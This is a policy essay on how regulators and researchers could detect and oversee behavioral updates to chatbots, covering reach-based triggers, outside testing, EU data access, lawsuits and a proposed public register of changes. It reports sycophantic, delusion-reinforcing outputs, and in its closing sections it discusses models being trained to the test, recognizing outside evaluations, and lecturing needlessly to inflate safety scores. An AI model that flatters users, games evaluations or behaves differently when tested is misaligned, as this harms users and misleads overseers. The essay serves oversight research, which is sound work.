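The argument rests mainly on the number of users. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.03 SD in dependence pushed 139,000 people per billion past a harmful level. A startup that made the same change for a million users would push about 139 people past it. The risk to each user is the same, but a 40-hour review that prevented all the harm would help a thousand times as many people at a company with a billion users.

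A capability test misses this difference because its thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations measure how much computing went into the model, and making Wren warmer would add almost nothing to that number. The companies would also find it hard to argue that reach can't be measured, since OpenAI already counts its users in the EU.

EU lawmakers already apply stricter rules to services with wider reach. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that the DSA's risk rules apply to the platforms with the widest reach "and therefore the most potential for impact". The AI Act also lets the Commission consider a model's number of users when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. Both laws use reach mostly to decide which companies or models to regulate, whereas the proposal would use it to decide which changes need a closer look.

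However, reach is an imperfect guide to harm. Suppose a general chatbot has 200 million users, of whom 0.15% are heavily attached to it, and a companion app has 20 million, of whom 3% are. (The user numbers and the 3% are invented.) A threshold of 45 million users would cover the chatbot, which has 300,000 heavily attached users, but miss the app, which has 600,000. A good trigger would need a lower threshold for services built around relationships.

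### Vague terms

A law would also have to define what counts as a change in behavior. Companies edit system prompts constantly, and nearly every edit to a default at OpenAI or Google reaches millions of people. If the law covered every edit, regulators would receive thousands of useless assessments. Limiting it to edits with a "significant effect on users" would require companies to know the effect before deciding whether to test for it.

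The DSA already has this problem. DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* calls systemic risk an "elusive" concept that leaves much room for interpretation. In practice, the company interprets it first because it knows the most about its own service. Depending on how cautious they are, companies may file far too much or nothing at all, and still be able to claim they followed the law.

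A narrower trigger could refer to things an auditor can verify from records. For example, the law might require an assessment when a company changes a reward signal for a model with over 45 million users, or when standard tests show that the new version agrees with users at least two percentage points more often. Wren's one-point increase would not meet the second condition, but the update could meet the first if the company changed a reward signal to produce the warmth. However, companies would learn to pass the chosen tests.

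### Free expression

In the United States, a law about how chatbots talk may conflict with the First Amendment, but the question is unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expression, but it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behavior. A chatbot trained on clicks raises a similar question. In May 2025, in an early ruling in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

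A rule that capped a chatbot's warmth would be easy to attack, and rightly so, because some people want a warm chatbot and are better off with one. A duty to test an update and publish the results would restrict the company much less, because it could still choose any tone, but that might not survive in court either. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California probably couldn't force social media companies to report how they define categories such as hate speech. A requirement to publish how often a chatbot takes the user's side in a quarrel might fare better, because that is a more factual matter than the meaning of hate speech.

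By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act lists negative effects on freedom of expression among the risks a company must assess. A company that made its chatbot blunter to reduce users' dependence on it would therefore also have to consider whether the change made the chatbot more likely to avoid some subjects.

### Officials who want a say in the answers

The most serious objection is that governments might use a safety rule to control what chatbots say. An official who can delay an update because it makes a chatbot too agreeable could also delay one because it makes the chatbot too critical of the government. Tone and content are hard to separate, since speaking about a minister in a "balanced" or "respectful" tone can amount to bias.

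This is a realistic possibility. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require the output to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. That order covers only government purchases, but it shows that officials in a democracy also have opinions about how a chatbot should answer.

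The law could reduce this danger by limiting the regulator to checking whether the company tested the update, reported the results accurately and followed the stop conditions it had set in advance. The regulator could not choose those conditions or demand a particular tone, and a court could review any order to delay a release. Even a regulator with such limited powers could have noticed the missing test for sycophancy in April 2025.

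That limit would let a company set stop conditions so lenient that no update would ever fail. If the company had to publish them, journalists and competitors could at least point this out. For a change in tone, weak published standards are probably less dangerous than strict ones written by a government that cares how a chatbot talks about it.

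## Who outside the company can check the effects?

If companies had to publish their stop conditions, outsiders could judge whether the conditions were strict enough. To check whether a company had followed them, outsiders would also need to know when an update went out, who received it and what the company's tests showed. For most updates, only the company knows all of this.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored the public documentation of nine AI developers. Eight kept a changelog, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) used it to describe changes in how an existing version behaves. None of the seven developers that ran their own chatbot disclosed exactly which version it was running. One person did the scoring, and a low score indicates poor documentation rather than misconduct.

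As Bagchi and colleagues noted, researchers register their plans before an experiment but platforms don't register their changes. A company that knew about a study could therefore adjust its algorithm to look better while the study ran. An AI company could do the same with one line in a system prompt.

### Testing the chatbot from outside

Anyone can ask a model the same question repeatedly and watch for changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, did this by sending a model the single letter "x" through an API once an hour and recording the probabilities it gave to the most likely first words of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so they compared each day's averages with the next day's and looked for unusually large jumps. Monitoring one model this way costs about 14 cents a year. They monitored 189 services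 for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI.

The method can detect very small changes but can't show what changed, and new hardware could trigger it as easily as a new model personality. It also requires an API that reveals the model's output probabilities, so it can't monitor the ChatGPT app.

To learn how behavior has changed, someone has to read or score the replies. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 test of GPT-5 through the API with August results from SpiralBench, a benchmark that one of them created. In August, harmful behaviors such as reinforcing delusions outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results barely changed, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the reversal. But two tests can't show which day the model changed, or whether people using the app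 saw the same change.

Small changes in behavior are much harder to detect this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several such studies and notes that none states how small a change it could have detected. In one study, when the same version of a model was asked the same question again, its answer changed 2.8% of the time for one model and 7.0% for another. Testing the app is also slow. Kirgis and colleagues' assistants pasted messages by hand and collected 280 replies from each model. That is about a sixth of the 1,600 needed to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 55% in how often a chatbot takes the user's side.

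Outside testers may also be breaking their contracts. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read to restrict it. Abraham and Bucknall propose a *safe harbor*, which would legally protect people who test models in good faith for research or auditing.

### Experiments and donated chats

A model's replies don't show how they affect the people who read them. Stray and colleagues studied social media feeds without the platforms' help by using a browser extension that intercepted the top 30 to 50 posts, sent them to the researchers' server and displayed them in a new order.

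An extension could also alter a chatbot's replies before the user sees them, for example by having another model remove the flattery. But the chatbot would continue the conversation from its original reply, so the user would be answering something the chatbot hadn't written. The extension could instead add a hidden instruction to each of the user's messages, which would imitate a change to the system prompt but not a change in training.

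Building a separate chatbot is simpler. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), researchers connected their own chat window to OpenAI's models and randomly assigned each person a system prompt that imitated either ChatGPT's usual style or a more sycophantic one. Such experiments need only the participants' permission, and random assignment makes cause and effect fairly clear. However, they test the researchers' imitation of an update rather than the update itself, usually for a few minutes or weeks.

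Outside researchers can study real use through donated chats. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their data from OpenAI, as EU privacy law entitles them to do, and share it. The researchers received about 138,000 conversations from a little over three years. After GPT-4o's release, the share of conversations in which people followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. People's habits also changed over those years, so the model may not explain all of the rise.

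The data include the name of the model behind each reply, but a name like "GPT-4o" covers many updates. Researchers can study the April 2025 update only because OpenAI published its dates. Even with those dates, 300 people would have had only about 1,000 conversations in the five days the update was live. If we assume, for illustration, that one in 20 was about a quarrel, researchers would need around 10,000 donors to get the 1,600 replies mentioned above.

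People who donate their chat logs also differ from other users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people who shared their Character.AI logs were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more to them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used logs from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them, so it can show how a crisis developed but not how common crises are.

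### Partnerships and their price

A company can solve most of these problems by giving researchers access. Researchers in the 2020 election studies with Meta had access that no browser extension could provide, but Meta still controlled the platform and made emergency changes during the experiment. *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023) argues that Facebook overstated the findings and reports that many of the researchers apparently disagreed with the company's account. Iyer had worked at Meta for more than four years, partly on these problems, so he knew the subject well, but his time there may also have biased him.

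Even independent projects may rely on a company. Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded two of the five algorithms that Stray and colleagues tested and supplied the software that scored posts for them. One of the two was among those that significantly reduced polarization. Google owns none of the study's three platforms, so the conflict is milder than Meta's, but readers should still know about it.

A good partnership agreement between a chatbot company and outside researchers would let the researchers choose the questions and publish without the company's approval. It would also require the company to log every change it makes to the chatbot during the study. The company could still refuse to sign, or end the partnership after an embarrassing result.

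### A legal right to data in Europe

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from the largest platforms and search engines, a group that has included ChatGPT since August 2026. Researchers can ask for data that is already publicly accessible on the service, which helps with studying posts on X but is of little use for studying private conversations. *Vetted* researchers can ask for internal data.

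Researchers apply to a national regulator to become vetted. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) sets out the conditions in Ireland, where OpenAI has its European company. One condition is that the data must be necessary and proportionate for research on the systemic risks listed in the law. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a formal request. The EU's rules give A/B test results, which researchers would need to check an update, as an example of data they can request.

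Researchers could apply from October 2025, but the process started slowly. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that by 20 May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had received any data. By September, at least one group, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, was using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take visitors away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

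In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), one team describes its rejected application for data from TikTok. The team applied on the first possible day and got its answer about 80 working days later. The application had failed five of seven criteria, including proof of independence from commercial interests and of adequate data security. Both are reasonable requirements for access to private data. But if a request about a chatbot took as long, the company might have replaced the version the researchers wanted to study before they got an answer.

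Researchers also get access more easily from some companies than from others. Bruns, a media researcher, writes that about three-quarters of applications to X fail, while TikTok approves about three-quarters of those it receives.

OpenAI's duties begin in January 2027, so nobody has yet tested Article 40 on a chatbot. OpenAI could argue that the article covers only search, and it can object to requests that would expose trade secrets. Researchers also have to know that an update happened before they can request data about it.

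### Auditors and government institutes

The auditors that the Digital Services Act requires have better access than most academics, but the public sees only their reports. These reports are so long and legalistic that Scott and Jahangir built an AI search tool to help people read them (*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026).

An auditor also has to know that the model it tested is the one people use. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 used names such as "gpt-5-main", while its API offered dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Abraham and Bucknall found no way for an outsider to match one to the other, and none of the nine developers offered a way to verify such a match. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, partly solves this by labeling each version with a *hash*, a code computed from its files. The code changes if anyone alters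 a file, but no one can tell from the code what the files contain.

Government institutes have technical staff and don't depend on the company for income. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models before release and helped run the largest trial of relationship-seeking chatbots. However, it relies on voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. Much of its work is also about dangerous capabilities. To check updates to tone, it would need to know about each update and have access to the model versions before and after it.

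### Attorneys general, the FTC and the courts

On 10 December 2025, 42 US attorneys general, the chief legal officers of states and territories, published a letter to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs* reports that they warned of "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and threatened civil and criminal prosecution if the companies didn't adopt adequate safeguards.

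The attorneys general's legal theory doesn't require a new AI law. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that they consider such outputs dark patterns, or designs that manipulate users. They also cited existing duties to warn people of risks and not to market defective products, and said companies must keep monitoring their products after release. Their letter asked companies to let outsiders test models before release and publish the results without the companies' approval, and to notify users exposed to harmful flattery. The letter isn't binding, but an attorney general can follow it with a subpoena.

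The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can order companies to answer questions without suspecting them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions, especially for effects on children and teenagers, and how they make money from engagement. But the FTC's similar study of social media companies, which began in December 2020, did not produce a report until September 2024.

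Lawsuits can uncover more about a single decision. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o. Seven more suits followed in California that November, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI released GPT-4o without adequate testing and designed it in ways that encouraged dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death.

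A court can order a company to produce internal messages and make employees testify under oath. That could settle, for example, what OpenAI's staff knew about sycophancy before the April 2025 update. The company and reporters give somewhat different accounts of this. Courts can also order a company to hand over chats. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a federal judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

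A lawsuit starts with an injury, and people don't sue over a 0.03 standard deviation increase in their dependence on a chatbot. The evidence may remain confidential, especially if the parties settle. Complaints give only one side's version of events. A jury that decides whether ChatGPT contributed to one death doesn't have to estimate how often that happens.

| Route | What it can see | What it can compel |
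|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | Replies, mostly through the API | Nothing |
| Independent experiments and donated chats | Effects on volunteers; donors' conversations | Copies of donors' own data |
| Company partnerships | Whatever the company agrees to share | Only what the contract promises |
| Article 40 | Internal data on systemic risks | Data, once a regulator approves the request |
| Auditors under the Digital Services Act | Test data, systems and staff | Cooperation with the audit |
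| Government institutes | Models, sometimes before release | Usually nothing |
| Regulators and courts | Internal messages, testimony and chat logs | Documents and testimony, usually after harm |

### Asking the public

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it would explore ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's defaults, as Georgetown Law noted. That August it published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, compared their views with its Model Spec and changed some passages. In a similar effort in 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on them. About half of those rules overlapped with Anthropic's own.

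These exercises can show what people want from a chatbot, but not what an update does to them. Their answers may still be a better guide than thumbs-up clicks, because someone who enjoys a flattering reply about their own quarrel might well say that chatbots should be honest when asked about the general rule. The public could also help decide which effects companies should measure, but in these exercises each company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

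### A minimum package

The closest existing proposal is in *Better Feeds* (2025), an expert group's report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center. The report calls on social media platforms to run holdout experiments of at least 12 months at all times, publish the combined results and have an independent party audit them. It also calls on platforms to disclose how they judge the teams that design their feeds. A similar disclosure rule for chatbots would have made OpenAI's reported goal of 5% more daily users public without a leak.

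Holdout results alone wouldn't tell outsiders which update caused an effect. For chatbots with at least 45 million users, a minimum package would have four parts:

- *A dated public register.* It would list every behavioral change that reaches more than 1% of users without their choosing it. Each entry would give the dates, the share of users at each stage, the intended effect, and whether the change came from training, the system prompt or a default. The company would file its stop conditions before testing and publish them on release.
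- *Results for a fixed set of welfare measures.* The company would publish them for the old and new versions, and later for the holdout group.
- *Old versions for researchers.* The company would keep each major version available for two years after withdrawing it.
- *Reports of reversals.* Within 30 days of undoing a change, the company would publish the reason, the number of people affected and any known harm, and notify those people.

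At 15 minutes per entry, a company that makes 500 changes a year would need only 125 hours a year to keep the register. It would be even more useful if each user's data export named the exact version behind every reply. Researchers could then compare donors who got an update early with donors who were still waiting for it, as long as the company had chosen the early group at random.

If 10,000 people donated their chats and answered a survey while 10% of users had the update, researchers could reliably detect an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, they would need about 97,000 donors. Outsiders could therefore check for moderate effects themselves, but would still depend on the company's data for the smallest ones.

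The choice of welfare measures also matters. Iyer and Schroeder cite an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm didn't affect general ratings of well-being. The company's researchers recommended asking about specific experiences instead. For a chatbot, that could mean asking users whether they had followed its advice and regretted it. Companies could add automated tests such as *DelusionEval* (2026), in which GPT-4o scored 30.0 for discouraging self-harm and GPT-5.4 scored 70.0. They should also measure unnecessary lecturing, or a model could improve its score by treating every sad message as an emergency.

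### Which parts survive the objections?

Privacy is a strong argument against giving outsiders raw conversations. Removing names isn't enough, because a chat about a divorce can identify both spouses, and only one of them agreed to use the chatbot. Even Karnam and colleagues, whose donors had consented, promised to delete the data within three years of finishing the project and not to share it. But the package doesn't require publishing conversations. The company can report totals and leave out very small groups, and researchers can test old versions with their own prompts.

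The trade secrets objection is stronger against publishing reward weights, which KGI wants for feeds. A competitor could copy the weights, and most outsiders would learn little from them without the model, so an auditor could inspect them instead. Disclosing that a company changed a reward signal on 12 January is much less sensitive, and competitors can often notice the result by using the product. An entry about a security fix could give only the date until the fix is complete.

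Gaming is the most serious problem for the welfare measures. If everyone knows the questions, a company can train its model to answer them well without improving anything else. The company could also recognize outside tests and treat them differently. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders questions that the company can't see. If a new version gained ten points on the public questions and none on the secret ones, that would be fairly good evidence that the company had trained it to the test. The holdout results are harder to game because they come from real users, but the company tallies them, so an auditor needs access to the underlying data.

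A government could apply political pressure by choosing measures that reward chatbots for respecting its officials, or by attacking outside checks altogether. The EU fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee called the decision a "secret censorship ruling", according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. The register gives officials little to exploit because it records what a company did and sets no target. The welfare measures are more vulnerable, so a body outside government should choose them, and the law shouldn't set a passing score.

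A duty to report reversals could discourage companies from making them. A company whose model flatters users slightly might leave it that way to avoid notifying a billion people. To reduce that incentive, companies should have to add a follow-up to every register entry after 90 days, whether or not they reversed the change. Old versions carry a different risk because companies withdrew some of them for good reason. Researchers could test those versions with simulated users on the company's own servers, and would need ethical approval before letting any person talk to one.

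The register and the reports of reversals therefore need almost no changes. Access to old versions needs restrictions on who can use them and how. The welfare measures are worth keeping only with secret questions and an auditor, and even then a good score would be weaker evidence than a bad one. If lawmakers adopt only one part, it should be the register, because researchers, auditors and courts can all do more once they know what changed and when.
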